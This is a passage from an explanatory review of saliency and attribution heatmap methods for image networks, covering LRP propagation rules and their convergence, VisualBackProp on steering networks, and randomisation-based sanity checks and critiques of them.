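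Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ.

Each unit passes on exactly as much as it receives, so the pixel scores add up to the logit, apart from any share that goes to constant terms in the network. This property is called conservation.

In a network of ReLUs and max-pooling, the basic rule gives the same result as multiplying each pixel by its derivative, so the heatmaps are noisy. The rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel and the divisor approaches zero. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a common variant that adds a small constant to the divisor.

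The z⁺ rule gives cleaner heatmaps by counting only positive contributions. It belongs to a wider family, the αβ rules, which multiply the positive shares by α and the negative shares by β, with α − β = 1. Suppose a unit has relevance 5 and its three inputs contributed 6, 2 and −3:

| Rule | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | 6 | 2 | −3 | 5 |
| z⁺ rule (α = 1, β = 0) | 3.75 | 1.25 | 0 | 5 |
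| α = 2, β = 1 | 7.5 | 2.5 | −5 | 5 |

All three rules conserve relevance, although they disagree about how much each input mattered.

Two other methods use the z⁺ rule under different names. Deep Taylor decomposition derives it from a local approximation of each layer. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) points out that Excitation Backprop describes it as a random walk. The walk starts at the output and goes back one layer at a time, moving from each unit to one of its inputs with a probability equal to that input's share of the positive contributions. A pixel's score is the probability that the walk ends there.

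### How later layers lose their influence

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) showed in *When Explanations Lie* that after the z⁺ rule passes relevance back through enough layers, it may matter little where the relevance started, much like the starting point of a long random walk. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, whose columns hold the shares that each unit gives to its inputs.

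Suppose a network has two units in every layer. The first unit always passes 0.6 of its relevance to the first unit below and 0.4 to the second, and the second unit passes 0.3 and 0.7. The table shows where the relevance goes when it all starts at one unit or the other.

| Layers passed | Starting at unit 1 | Starting at unit 2 | Gap between first entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | (0.3, 0.7) | 0.3 |
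| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.39, 0.61) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.444, 0.556) | (0.417, 0.583) | 0.027 |

If the two starting units stand for "cat" and "dog", their heatmaps become almost the same after three layers. After ten layers, the gap between them is about 0.000006. The product of the matrices approaches rank 1, which means its columns are multiples of one another. Such a matrix produces the same pattern whatever vector it multiplies, so the later layers can change only the pattern's scale or sign. Software normally rescales a heatmap before displaying it, which hides any change of scale.

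Each layer in this example multiplies the gap by 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. When the shares add up to 1, the gap can widen only if some of them are negative. For example, if one unit gave shares of 1.4 and −0.4 and the other gave −0.3 and 1.3, each layer would multiply the gap by 1.4 − (−0.3) = 1.7.

Sixt and colleagues proved convergence for an infinite product of non-negative matrices, with some exceptions, such as when columns are at right angles to each other. A real network has finitely many layers, and its convolutions spread relevance only locally, which slows convergence. Sixt and colleagues therefore measured convergence on 200 images by sending two random vectors back from the same layer and calculating the cosine similarity between the results, which is 1 when both point in the same direction.

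On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity reached at least 0.99 for nearly every modified backpropagation method that Sixt and colleagues tried. Even in a six-layer network, the median for the z⁺ rule was within a millionth of 1. For one photograph, the z⁺ heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical. Scrambling the weights of later layers also barely changed the failing methods' heatmaps.

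The methods that failed included Deep Taylor decomposition, Excitation Backprop and LRP with the z⁺ rule or the common setting α = 2, β = 1. PatternAttribution, which combines the weights with an estimate of the signal in the data, also failed, as did DeconvNet, guided backpropagation and RectGrad, which keeps only the largest signals. These last three methods apply a threshold to the backward signal, so a product of fixed matrices does not describe them, and Sixt and colleagues refer to Nie and colleagues' theory instead. The basic LRP rule did not converge, but they count it as a gradient method because it equals the derivative times the input.

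DeepLIFT was the only modified method to pass. It explains the difference between the logits for the image and a reference, such as a blurred copy. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights turn one into the other during the backward pass, so the two can influence each other at every layer. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged as well, which is good evidence that the interaction preserves the influence of later layers.

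Earlier fixes solved only part of the problem. One used the basic LRP rule in the fully connected layers and an αβ rule in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, changing the class could then make whole regions of the heatmap brighter or darker, but could not change the details within them. Contrastive LRP subtracts a heatmap for all the other classes from the heatmap for the chosen class. If the two are nearly identical, only a tiny difference remains, which rescaling then magnifies. Contrastive Excitation Backprop introduces negative values only at the final layer, so in a network with more fully connected layers, the heatmap would again stop depending on the class.

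### Do the pictures show what the network used?

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, agree that these heatmaps resemble the input, but do not regard this as a failure. They hold that the heatmaps show the input information that the model uses in its decision, and that users have misread them as scores for pixels. Their theory covers guided backpropagation, RectGrad, Deep Taylor decomposition and LRP with the z⁺ rule, but not DeconvNet.

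According to Zheng and colleagues, all four methods drop terms from the true gradient, which brings the backward signal closer to the layer's own activations. In the eight-filter example, this happens because the filters that responded all point partly in the patch's direction. Subtracting some of them pulls the sum away from the patch, so leaving out the subtractions brings it closer. Zheng and colleagues proved that the signal approaches the input when the random weights favour no direction, a weaker condition than the normal distribution that Nie and colleagues assumed. They also proved, under simplified conditions, that a closer match at one layer improves the match at the layer below.

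They tested this on VGG-16 by starting with the true gradient and switching to a modified rule one layer at a time, from the top down. The cosine similarity between the heatmap and the photograph rose as they switched more layers. It was higher for a random network than for a trained one, as their theory predicts. In the trained network, colour disappeared in the lower layers and background in the higher ones. These results support their account of how the pictures arise and fit Nie and colleagues' finding that training removes parts of the image.

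Zheng and colleagues respond to the criticism that the heatmaps ignore later layers by setting most of the weights in the upper layers to zero. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept only 0.25% of the input units. The heatmaps lost much of their content, so they do respond to some changes in the upper layers. But this result doesn't help a user who wants to know what the model learned, because replacing the trained weights with random ones leaves the heatmaps largely intact. The upper layers seem to matter mainly because they let the signal through.

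Zheng and colleagues also fed heatmaps back into a model as if they were photographs. They used guided backpropagation on a ResNet-18 that classified 92.47% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and measured how far the evidence for the original answer changed:

S = 1 − (total change in the evidence) / (total original evidence).

Here the evidence is the set of final-layer features, each multiplied by its weight for the chosen class. S is 1 if nothing changes, and negative if the total change is larger than the original evidence. The images fell into two groups, one with positive scores and one with negative, and the model was right more often on the positive group. The score may therefore help to predict errors. It is a weaker test of whether the heatmap explains the model's answer, because a heatmap that redraws a dog's outline gives the model a drawing of a dog. An edge drawing made without any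 network might also preserve the answer, and the experiment would need that comparison to show that the heatmap identifies the information the model used.

Zheng and colleagues also tested their heatmaps on backdoored models, where the cause of a decision is better known. A backdoored model has learned to give an attacker's chosen answer whenever an image contains a hidden trigger. They tried four kinds of trigger, each of which worked more than 99% of the time, and the heatmaps highlighted the trigger in all four. When they fed the heatmaps back into the model, its decision stayed much the same for two kinds and changed greatly for the other two, including one that slightly warps the image. The highlighting is some evidence that the heatmaps are faithful, but a method that redraws edges would show a visible patch even if the model ignored it. Comparing the heatmaps with those of a clean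 model given the same patched images would show whether the highlighting depends on the model's use of the trigger.

The alignment account therefore supports only a modest use of these heatmaps. A guided backpropagation image from a trained network can show which edges and textures pass through its convolutional filters, which may help an engineer see what a layer discards. It cannot show which of those features made the model predict "cat" rather than "dog", because the image is nearly the same for either class.

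### Backward rules proposed in 2026

Several of the 2026 proposals are designed to guarantee conservation, but conservation does not prevent the loss of class information. In the two-unit example, the shares add up to 1 at every layer, so no relevance is lost, yet the heatmaps for the two classes become the same.

Gibaru and Nyiri (2026), in *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, derive the LRP rules from a single optimisation problem. Each rule is the relevance-conserving split whose proportions match a chosen reference, such as the positive contributions. They state that their theorem does not guarantee faithfulness. One of their new rules sends most of a unit's relevance to its positive contributions when the unit is very active, and to its negative contributions when it is weakly active. All these shares are non-negative, so the rule produces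 the kind of matrix product that Sixt and colleagues warned about.

On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, this rule scored best of those tested on a measure that removes pixels. That result does not rule out convergence because, as Zheng and colleagues argue, high-scoring pixels tend to feed many active units, so removing them disturbs the decision anyway. Gibaru and Nyiri also report that in 200 photographs of cats and dogs, the head received about 2.5 times as much relevance per pixel as the body. They used the new rule and the z⁺ rule. Since z⁺ heatmaps barely depend on the class in VGG-16, the difference may partly reflect how much detail a head contains.

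In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extend LRP to many vision transformer designs by breaking each network into four types of operation, each with a rule that conserves relevance. They found that simpler extensions of LRP could lose all their relevance deep in the network, or inflate it several-fold, and still produce heatmaps centred on the object. Their method mostly uses the derivative times the input, which keeps negative values and so should be less prone to convergence. However, it uses the z⁺ rule where the network reduces its resolution, which could bring back some convergence. Comparing heatmaps for different classes would show how much convergence returns.

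*Playing the Network Backward* provides more direct evidence. It describes the backward pass as a game between two players who choose routes through the network. The gradient and the αβ rules are special cases of this game, and changing the game gives new rules. On a vision transformer, the best new rule scored 0.711 for how much of the heatmap fell inside the object's outline, compared with 0.644 for the best existing method. But it scored 7.48 on a pixel-removal test, worse than the standard αβ rule's 6.97 (lower is better).

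With all the weights randomised, heatmaps from the standard rule (α = 2, β = 1) still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, the highest of any method tested. The new rules tuned for locating objects were only slightly more sensitive to the weights. The routes that relevance took through the network did change greatly, differing from the originals about as much as the routes in two unrelated random networks differ from each other. The heatmap shows only the sum of the routes that end at each pixel, which hides most of that change.

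## VisualBackProp: what a self-driving network looks at

*VisualBackProp* (Bojarski, Firner and colleagues, 2016) introduced a method that makes a heatmap only from the values in a network's feature maps. Modified backpropagation instead starts from a chosen output, although the choice often has little effect on the heatmap. Most of the method's developers worked at the chip company NVIDIA on networks that steer a car from camera images, and they wanted a debugging tool that could run in real time.

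VisualBackProp assumes that each layer discards some irrelevant information, so whatever is still active in the last convolutional layer should matter most. That layer is coarse, while earlier layers have finer detail but also respond to a lot that is irrelevant. VisualBackProp multiplies the layers' activations together, which keeps the fine detail only where the deeper layers are also active.

### Averaging, enlarging and multiplying

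The method takes the feature maps after each ReLU in an ordinary forward pass and averages them within each layer, leaving one map per layer. It then enlarges the deepest average to the size of the layer below, using a transposed convolution with the same filter size and stride as the network's own layer but with every weight set to 1. It multiplies the enlarged map, position by position, by the average for the layer below. It enlarges the product in the same way and continues down to the size of the image, then rescales the values to run from 0 to 1.

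Suppose the last layer has two 2 × 2 feature maps, one with rows (0, 4) and (2, 0) and the other with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0). Their average has rows (0, 3) and (1, 0). With a 2 × 2 filter and a stride of 2, the transposed convolution copies each value across its own block of four. The layer below has a 4 × 4 average:

| Row | Deep average, enlarged | Average of layer below | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
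| 1 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 1, 0, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0, 3, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 6, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 1, 1 | 0, 3, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 0, 0, 1 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 0.33, 0, 0, 0 |

The brightest part of the heatmap is the short vertical line in the third column. The largest value in the lower layer, the 3 in the third row, ends up half as bright because the deep layer responds only weakly there. Activity in the top left and bottom right disappears, since the deep average is zero in both places.

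In practice the filters usually overlap. With a 3 × 3 filter and a stride of 2, some positions receive four copies and others only one, so even a uniform deep map would come out as a fine grid.

*Deep Steering* (2017) uses a variant that adds each layer's average back after the multiplication. In the example, the 1 in the top left corner would then remain even though the deep layer is inactive there. The added averages may be one reason the variant's heatmaps highlighted the outline of a valley as well as lane markings and nearby vehicles.

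### What the theorem covers

Bojarski and colleagues justify the method by treating the network as a system of flows. Each pixel sends its value along every path of connections that leads to the last convolutional layer. Each connection multiplies the flow by its weight, and each unit loses some of the flow to its bias, which here means an amount subtracted before the ReLU. The contribution of a pixel with value x is

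φ = x · Σ Π w · a / (a + b),

where the product runs over the connections in a path and the sum over all paths. Here w is the connection's weight, and a and b are the activation and bias of the unit it leads to. They proved that VisualBackProp instead computes

c · x · Σ Π a,

where c is the same for every pixel. The proof assumes convolutional layers with ReLUs, no pooling and a stride of 1, though they state that the analysis also works for other strides.

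The second formula leaves out the weights, which can matter even when there are few paths to add up. Suppose two pixels, each with value 1, feed a single unit through weights of 2 and −1, with no bias. The unit's activation is 1, and there is only one path from each pixel. The pixels contribute 2 and −1, but VisualBackProp gives them the same score. Bojarski and colleagues argue that leaving out the weights makes little difference when filters are small, because there are then few paths, but they left it to future work to find out whether the two formulas rank pixels in nearly the same order.

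Leaving out the weights also makes the heatmap depend on the scale of each feature map, which can change without affecting the network's output. Suppose a filter's weights and bias are multiplied by 10, and the weights that the next layer applies to its feature map are divided by 10. The network's output stays the same, but the feature map now counts ten times as much in the average. Doing this to the second deep map in the example would change the deep average to (0, 12) and (1, 0), and the 0.5 in the heatmap would fall to 0.125.

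### Speed and results on steering networks

VisualBackProp took 2.0 milliseconds per image on a laptop graphics card, compared with 24.6 for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It is fast because it handles only one map per layer. In the last convolutional layer of the test networks, 128 feature maps feed 128 others through 16,384 3 × 3 grids of weights. VisualBackProp replaces them all with a single grid of ones.

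Bojarski and colleagues trained two networks to predict the steering wheel angle from a single camera image. They used 190,000 images for training and 20,000 for testing, all from a public driving dataset released by Udacity, an online education company. Lane markings gradually stood out in heatmaps made at intervals during training. In one pair of consecutive frames, the left lane marking disappeared and the highlighting moved to the right one. In a sharp turn where the prediction was off by more than 20 degrees, the heatmap highlighted cues that the researchers considered poor.

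They compared these heatmaps with those from LRP only by eye, and found them very similar. This mostly shows that the heatmaps are plausible, since lane markings are among the sharpest edges on a road and many methods would highlight them. It is more informative that the heatmaps left out horizontal lines painted across the road. These lines are just as sharp, so their absence suggests that the deeper layers had stopped responding to them.

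### Shifting the highlighted pixels

A year later, *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) tested whether the highlighted regions control the steering of PilotNet, an NVIDIA network with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. PilotNet outputs 1/r, where r is the turning radius. The heatmaps highlighted lane lines and the bases of cars. On a street without lane lines they highlighted the parked cars, and on another road they highlighted the grass at the edge.

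For each image, they selected the pixels with heatmap scores above a threshold and widened the selection by 30 pixels, since units in deeper layers respond to larger areas of the image. They then moved the selected pixels sideways, left the rest in place, and ran PilotNet on the result. For comparison, they moved only the unselected pixels, and then the whole image. They repeated this for a range of distances and took the median change in the output over 200 images.

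Moving the highlighted regions changed the steering in proportion to the distance moved, and by nearly as much as moving the whole image. Moving the background had a much smaller effect. Bojarski and colleagues plotted these results but did not report the slopes of the curves. They concluded that the method finds the most important regions for steering, and *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) also treats the result as confirmation that the regions are relevant.

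The test is much better evidence than the look of the heatmaps because it changes the image and measures what the network does, but it does not show that the heatmaps are precise. In *Saliency-Guided Domain Adaptation for Left-Hand Driving in Autonomous Steering*, Mehraban, Glaser and colleagues (2025) gave PilotNet images of 200 × 66 pixels to match NVIDIA's data. If the 2017 test applied its 30-pixel margin at that size, a single highlighted pixel would have grown into a region 61 pixels across, almost the full height of the image. The selection could then have included most of the road, and moving most of the road would change the steering regardless of how good the heatmap was.

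The background also tends to contain sky and plain tarmac, which look much the same after a shift. An ordinary edge detector might therefore have passed the test too. A useful control would have been to shift an equally large area selected by an edge detector.

Shifting all the highlighted regions together also cannot show whether each one matters. *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017) tested regions separately in a steering network with a built-in attention layer, which weights parts of the image. On two driving datasets, 62% and 58% of the regions that received attention had no significant effect on the network's output. A convincing heatmap can therefore contain many irrelevant regions, although these percentages do not carry over to VisualBackProp, which works differently.

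### No signal from the output

VisualBackProp stops at the last convolutional layer, so its heatmap doesn't depend on the fully connected layers, which turn the feature maps into a steering angle. Replacing all the weights in those layers with random numbers would make the car steer erratically but leave the heatmap unchanged.

VisualBackProp does not take a class as input, so for a given image its heatmap for "cat" is identical to its heatmap for "dog". This is a serious flaw when explaining a classifier. In 2016 Bojarski and colleagues also applied VisualBackProp to traffic signs and ImageNet photographs. Those heatmaps can show where the convolutional layers were active, but not why the network preferred one class to another. DeconvNet has a similar problem when the user picks the most active feature map.

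Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju and colleagues, avoids this because its weights depend on the chosen output, which can be a steering angle as well as a class. Chalom (2024), in *The Application of Attribution Methods to Explain an End-To-End Model*, trained six networks on NVIDIA's steering task and measured how much of the Grad-CAM signal fell on each kind of object. By this measure, three of the six had learned something meaningful about their surroundings. Two deliberately simple networks did well on the training data but poorly on other data, and their Grad-CAM signal was close to zero.

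The missing output signal matters less for a network that predicts only a steering angle, because there is no other output to confuse with steering and training gives the convolutional layers little reason to keep features that are useless for it. An engineer can therefore get a reasonable answer from VisualBackProp about whether the network detects a faded lane marking. But the heatmap still cannot show which way each object pushes the steering. A parked car on the right may push it to the left while a lane marking on the left pushes it back, and both would look bright, so the heatmap could not explain why the car turned left.

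Heatmaps can have uses that don't require them to explain the network's decision. Mohseni, Jagadeesh and Wang (2019), in *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems*, trained a second network to predict PilotNet's steering error from its VisualBackProp heatmaps. They counted an error of more than five degrees as unsafe. For steering angles below 30 degrees, the second network caught 42% of unsafe errors, compared with 18% when it was given camera images instead. Between 60 and 90 degrees, both versions caught 68%. The heatmaps seem to contain some information about when PilotNet will fail, but Mohseni and colleagues did not report how often the second network raised false alarms. A network that raises more alarms will also catch more errors.

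VisualBackProp suits newer driving networks less well than single-output ones. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020) describes a later PilotNet that outputs lane boundaries and a planned path. VisualBackProp would give one heatmap for all of these outputs. The models in *Driving the Wrong Way* (2026) also take in the car's speed, its acceleration and a command such as "left" or "right". If a network adds the command after its convolutional layers, the heatmap for the same image will be identical for every command.

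### Recent uses

Researchers still use VisualBackProp on steering networks. *Synaptic Activation and Dual Liquid Dynamics for Interpretable Bio-Inspired Models* (Farsang and Grosu, 2026) compares nine lane-keeping networks. All nine share a convolutional design, followed by different kinds of recurrent layer, which carry information from earlier frames. In summer scenes, the network with the widely used LSTM layer highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, while the types that Farsang and Grosu favour kept mostly to the road. The favoured types' heatmaps also changed least when random noise was added to 1,600 images from each of two seasons.

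They present the heatmaps as showing which pixels have the most impact at each moment, but VisualBackProp does not use the recurrent layers or anything the network remembers from earlier frames. As Farsang and Grosu note, these layers can affect the heatmaps only by changing what the convolutional layers learn during training. The noise test therefore measures how stable the convolutional features are. A stable heatmap is not necessarily faithful, since one that stays the same while the steering changes would be a poor explanation.

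Unlike VisualBackProp, Integrated Gradients starts from the output. It adds up the output's derivatives along a straight path from a baseline image, such as a black one, to the real image. *TuringPAI* (2026) applies it to a car's planned path across seven camera views. The paper compares two models' heatmaps by eye in two scenes, and notes that few evaluations of driving models that combine vision, language and action have used such heatmaps.

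Mehraban and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to study how PilotNet adapts from American roads to Australian ones, where cars drive on the left. They measured how much of the heatmap fell on the left, centre and right of the road. A network trained on American images had 25% of its heatmap on the left. Training on mirror images of the same roads raised this to 75%, but that network steered worst of the four they tested, with a mean squared error of 930. The best network, trained on mirror images and then on Australian roads, had 53% on the left and an error of 3.5.

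## Randomising the network to see whether the heatmap changes

We can detect that a method such as VisualBackProp ignores some of a network's layers by scrambling those layers and comparing the heatmaps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this kind of comparison into two tests that work for any heatmap method. The weight test replaces a network's trained weights with random numbers. The label test trains a second network on shuffled labels, so that it cannot learn what distinguishes the classes. A heatmap that stays the same after either change does not show what the network learned.

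### The weight test

Adebayo and colleagues first replaced the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random draws from a normal distribution. They then recomputed the heatmap and compared it with the original. They randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until no trained weights remained. In a second version, they randomised one layer at a time and kept the trained weights everywhere else, which shows how much the heatmap depends on each layer.

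One of the networks was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier whose top five predictions included the correct class for 93.9% of test images. They randomised it in 17 steps. They also used two small networks, one convolutional and one fully connected, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothes). On the digits, the convolutional network reached 99.2% accuracy and the fully connected one 98.7%.

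They compared heatmaps with four measures. Two were rank correlations, one of the signed scores and one of their absolute values. The third was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch, and the fourth compared the directions of edges. To find out how unrelated heatmaps score, they compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs to random noise. All four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero.

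The gradient map and Grad-CAM changed as the weights became random. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation picture by a Grad-CAM heatmap, stayed almost the same on every network and dataset, whether Adebayo and colleagues randomised the layers cumulatively or one at a time. They also tested a network that estimates children's ages from bone X-rays. Its guided backpropagation picture was virtually indistinguishable from the one for a network with entirely random weights, so a doctor could not have used the picture to find out whether the network had learned anything.

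Grad-CAM's result is less clear than the gradient map's. On Inception v3, its SSIM scores stayed about as high as those of the two methods that failed. Grad-CAM maps are smooth blobs, which may get high SSIM scores even when they differ, so the evidence that Grad-CAM passes comes from the other measures and from how the maps look.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists deconvolution as one of the methods that failed, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test DeconvNet. Nie and colleagues' theory suggests, though, that it would do badly on networks with max-pooling.

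### Changes that absolute values hide

Two other methods, Integrated Gradients and the derivative multiplied by the pixel's value, gave mixed results. In their heatmaps for a photograph of a bird, the bird's shape remained visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of the network. The rank correlation of the absolute scores also stayed high, but the correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the researchers randomised the top layers.

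A four-pixel example shows how this can happen. Suppose that randomising the network changes only the signs of some derivatives:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Derivative, trained network | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Derivative, random network | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Heatmap, trained network | 1 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Heatmap, random network | 1 | −2 | −6 | 9 |

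The rank correlation between the two heatmaps is 0.2, but between their absolute values it is 1. In a real network the sizes of the derivatives change too, but the pixel values still dominate the product. A black pixel scores zero whatever its derivative, so a white digit on a black background always shows up in the heatmap.

Integrated Gradients therefore passes the test only if the comparison keeps the signs, which show whether each pixel counts for or against the class. A program that displays only absolute values discards the signs, the part of the heatmap that depends most on the weights.

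### Networks trained on shuffled labels

For the label test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels of MNIST and Fashion MNIST and trained networks until they predicted the shuffled labels of more than 95% of the training images. Because the shuffled labels had no real link to the images, the networks could only memorise the training set, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Adebayo and colleagues then compared these networks' heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels, using the same test images.

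Gradient maps changed substantially, and Grad-CAM maps broke into more disconnected pieces. Guided pictures changed somewhat, but most of the digit still had positive scores. With Integrated Gradients, many scores changed sign, but the digit remained easy to see. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could mistake such a heatmap for a legitimate explanation, although the network had learned nothing general about digits.

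The label test has an advantage over the weight test, because the second network has fitted its training data. On these datasets, though, some similarity between the heatmaps is unavoidable, because even a network that memorises its images has to use the digit, which is the only thing in the picture.

### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks where the brightness of an image changes sharply. It uses no network and no training data, so it would fail both tests. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with heatmaps for Inception v3 and found some of them strikingly similar. The heatmaps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the closest match. Edges often trace the object that the network named, so readers can easily take them as the reason for its answer. The researchers also blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, and the guided methods'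 heatmaps looked much the same as before.

They traced part of this resemblance to convolution itself, using a network with one random filter, a ReLU and a logit that adds up all the responses. The derivative at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights that reach it from active positions. For example, take the pixels 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 and suppose the random filter is (−2, 1). The responses are −1, −1, 3, −5 and −5, so only the third position is active, and the derivatives are

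(0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0).

The heatmap marks the step from 1 to 5, although the network has learned nothing. In a flat area away from the borders, neighbouring positions are either all active or all inactive, so every pixel gets the same score.

This example uses the true gradient, which passed the weight test in deep networks. Visible edges in a heatmap therefore don't prove that a method ignores the weights. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but their derivation covers only one layer.

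### What scrambling from the top leaves in place

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) accept that a heatmap should depend on the network's weights, but object to using the weight-randomisation test to rank methods. Several of them had helped develop layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), and some versions of LRP do badly on the test.

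Their first objection is that noise does well on the test. SSIM depends on how much the scores in two patches vary together, which for independent noise is zero on average. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore get an almost perfect score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, so some of the gradient map's good result may come from that noise and not from any greater dependence on what the network learned.

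The second objection is that randomising the top layers first leaves the lower layers still extracting the features they learned. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the layers above can't either, so a faithful heatmap should score it near zero both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues kept VGG-16 intact up to its twelfth layer and randomised the rest five times. In LRP heatmaps of the resulting networks, grass and the surface of a lake stayed unimportant, while the outline of a fish and the features of a face still stood out.

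Strong activations also tend to keep their influence when the layers above them are randomised. Suppose the last trained layer has two equally large groups of units, and every activation in the first group is at least ten times as large as any in the second. Random weights connect both groups to a unit above. Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that if the first group's total contribution to that unit is positive, the second group's total has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. The effect is weaker when strong activations are rare. With 100 times as many weak units as strong ones, the bound rises to 25%.

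ResNets preserve even more, because their skip connections carry values past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 logits remained strongly correlated with their original values. Since the output had changed little, a faithful heatmap should have changed little too. A method that produced a completely different heatmap would score better on the weight test despite explaining the network worse.

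They also found that the weight test and pixel removal can disagree about which methods are better. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they blurred the patches that each method scored highest. Guided backpropagation and several LRP variants were much better than gradient methods at finding patches that affected the output, the reverse of their order on the weight test. They concluded that the weight test can show whether a heatmap responds to randomisation at all, but cannot rank two methods that both respond.

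These are good reasons not to treat a small change as a failure when only the top layers are random. They are a much weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose heatmap stayed the same after Adebayo and colleagues randomised every layer. The network then had no trained features left to shape the heatmap, so the result fits better with Nie and colleagues' explanation that random filters send back a copy of the image.

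### The influence of the task

The result can also depend on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a faithful heatmap for a trained MNIST network should highlight the digit. A random network may respond to the digit too, so its heatmap could look the same even if the method is sound. ImageNet photographs often pose a similar problem because they have one object in the middle. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it determines both what the network learns and which images the test uses.

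Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to treat part of the image differently from how a random network treats it. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to classify images as complete or incomplete. The trained network's guided picture of a complete digit clearly differed from a random network's.

In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Both reached 99% accuracy, and their guided pictures highlighted the object each network had to recognise. They also placed pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name the one that belonged to a chosen group of classes. It was right about 77% of the time. For the espresso and baboon, the trained network's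 guided picture highlighted only the espresso, while the pictures for a random network and a network without this training highlighted both.

Guided backpropagation and the gradient map both passed on these tasks. Yona and Greenfeld judged the maps by eye and published only a few examples, but these are enough to show that guided backpropagation's pictures depend at least partly on the weights. This agrees with Nie and colleagues' finding that trained convolutional filters remove parts of the picture, but it does not make the pictures any more specific to a class.

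Itazuri, Fukuhara and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?*, had already disputed the original result on ordinary photographs. They wanted to compare standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to fool them. They applied guided backpropagation to random, standard and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. The pictures differed greatly between the three versions, and they concluded that the method does depend on the weights. The pictures for the adversarially trained networks left out fine texture, such as a dog's hair or the pattern on an insect's wing.

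Itazuri and colleagues did not calculate similarity scores, so their result is hard to compare with Adebayo and colleagues' numbers. The two groups also used different networks and displayed the results differently, with Itazuri and colleagues keeping the colours of the raw scores. Both groups may have seen the same thing and described it differently. A random network's guided picture reproduces nearly the whole photograph, while a trained network's reproduces only parts of it. The two pictures share most of their outlines but differ in texture and background. Itazuri and colleagues recommend always viewing a guided picture beside one from a baseline network, which would let a user see what training had removed.

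### Revised tests

*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposes two repairs to the weight test. To deal with noise, the first averages the heatmaps for 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before each comparison. It also randomises the network from the bottom up, so that the trained features disappear first.

Averaging made the gradient methods look considerably worse, because their heatmaps before and after randomisation became more alike. Guided backpropagation and LRP with the z⁺ rule barely changed. This supports Binder and colleagues' claim that noise had helped the gradient methods. But noise explains only a small part of the difference between methods, since the largest gap in SSIM fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

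The second revision stops comparing pairs of heatmaps. It sorts a heatmap's scores into bins and calculates the entropy

ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of pixels in bin i. Entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores are spread evenly. The test result is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network:

q = (ξ_random − ξ_trained) / ξ_trained.

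For instance, if 70% of the pixels in a trained network's heatmap fall in one bin and 10% in each of three others, the heatmap's entropy is 0.94. If randomising the network spreads the pixels evenly over the four bins, the entropy rises to 1.39 and q is 0.47. Hedström and colleagues reason that a random network carries less information, so a faithful heatmap of it should be more disordered.

Hedström and colleagues applied this test to ten methods on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the gradient map and SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image. No method was consistently best. In some cases Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad and one form of LRP ranked below a heatmap of random numbers, though only by small margins. The heatmaps from all ten methods changed at least somewhat when the network was randomised, so the researchers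 count every method as passing the yes-or-no version of the test.

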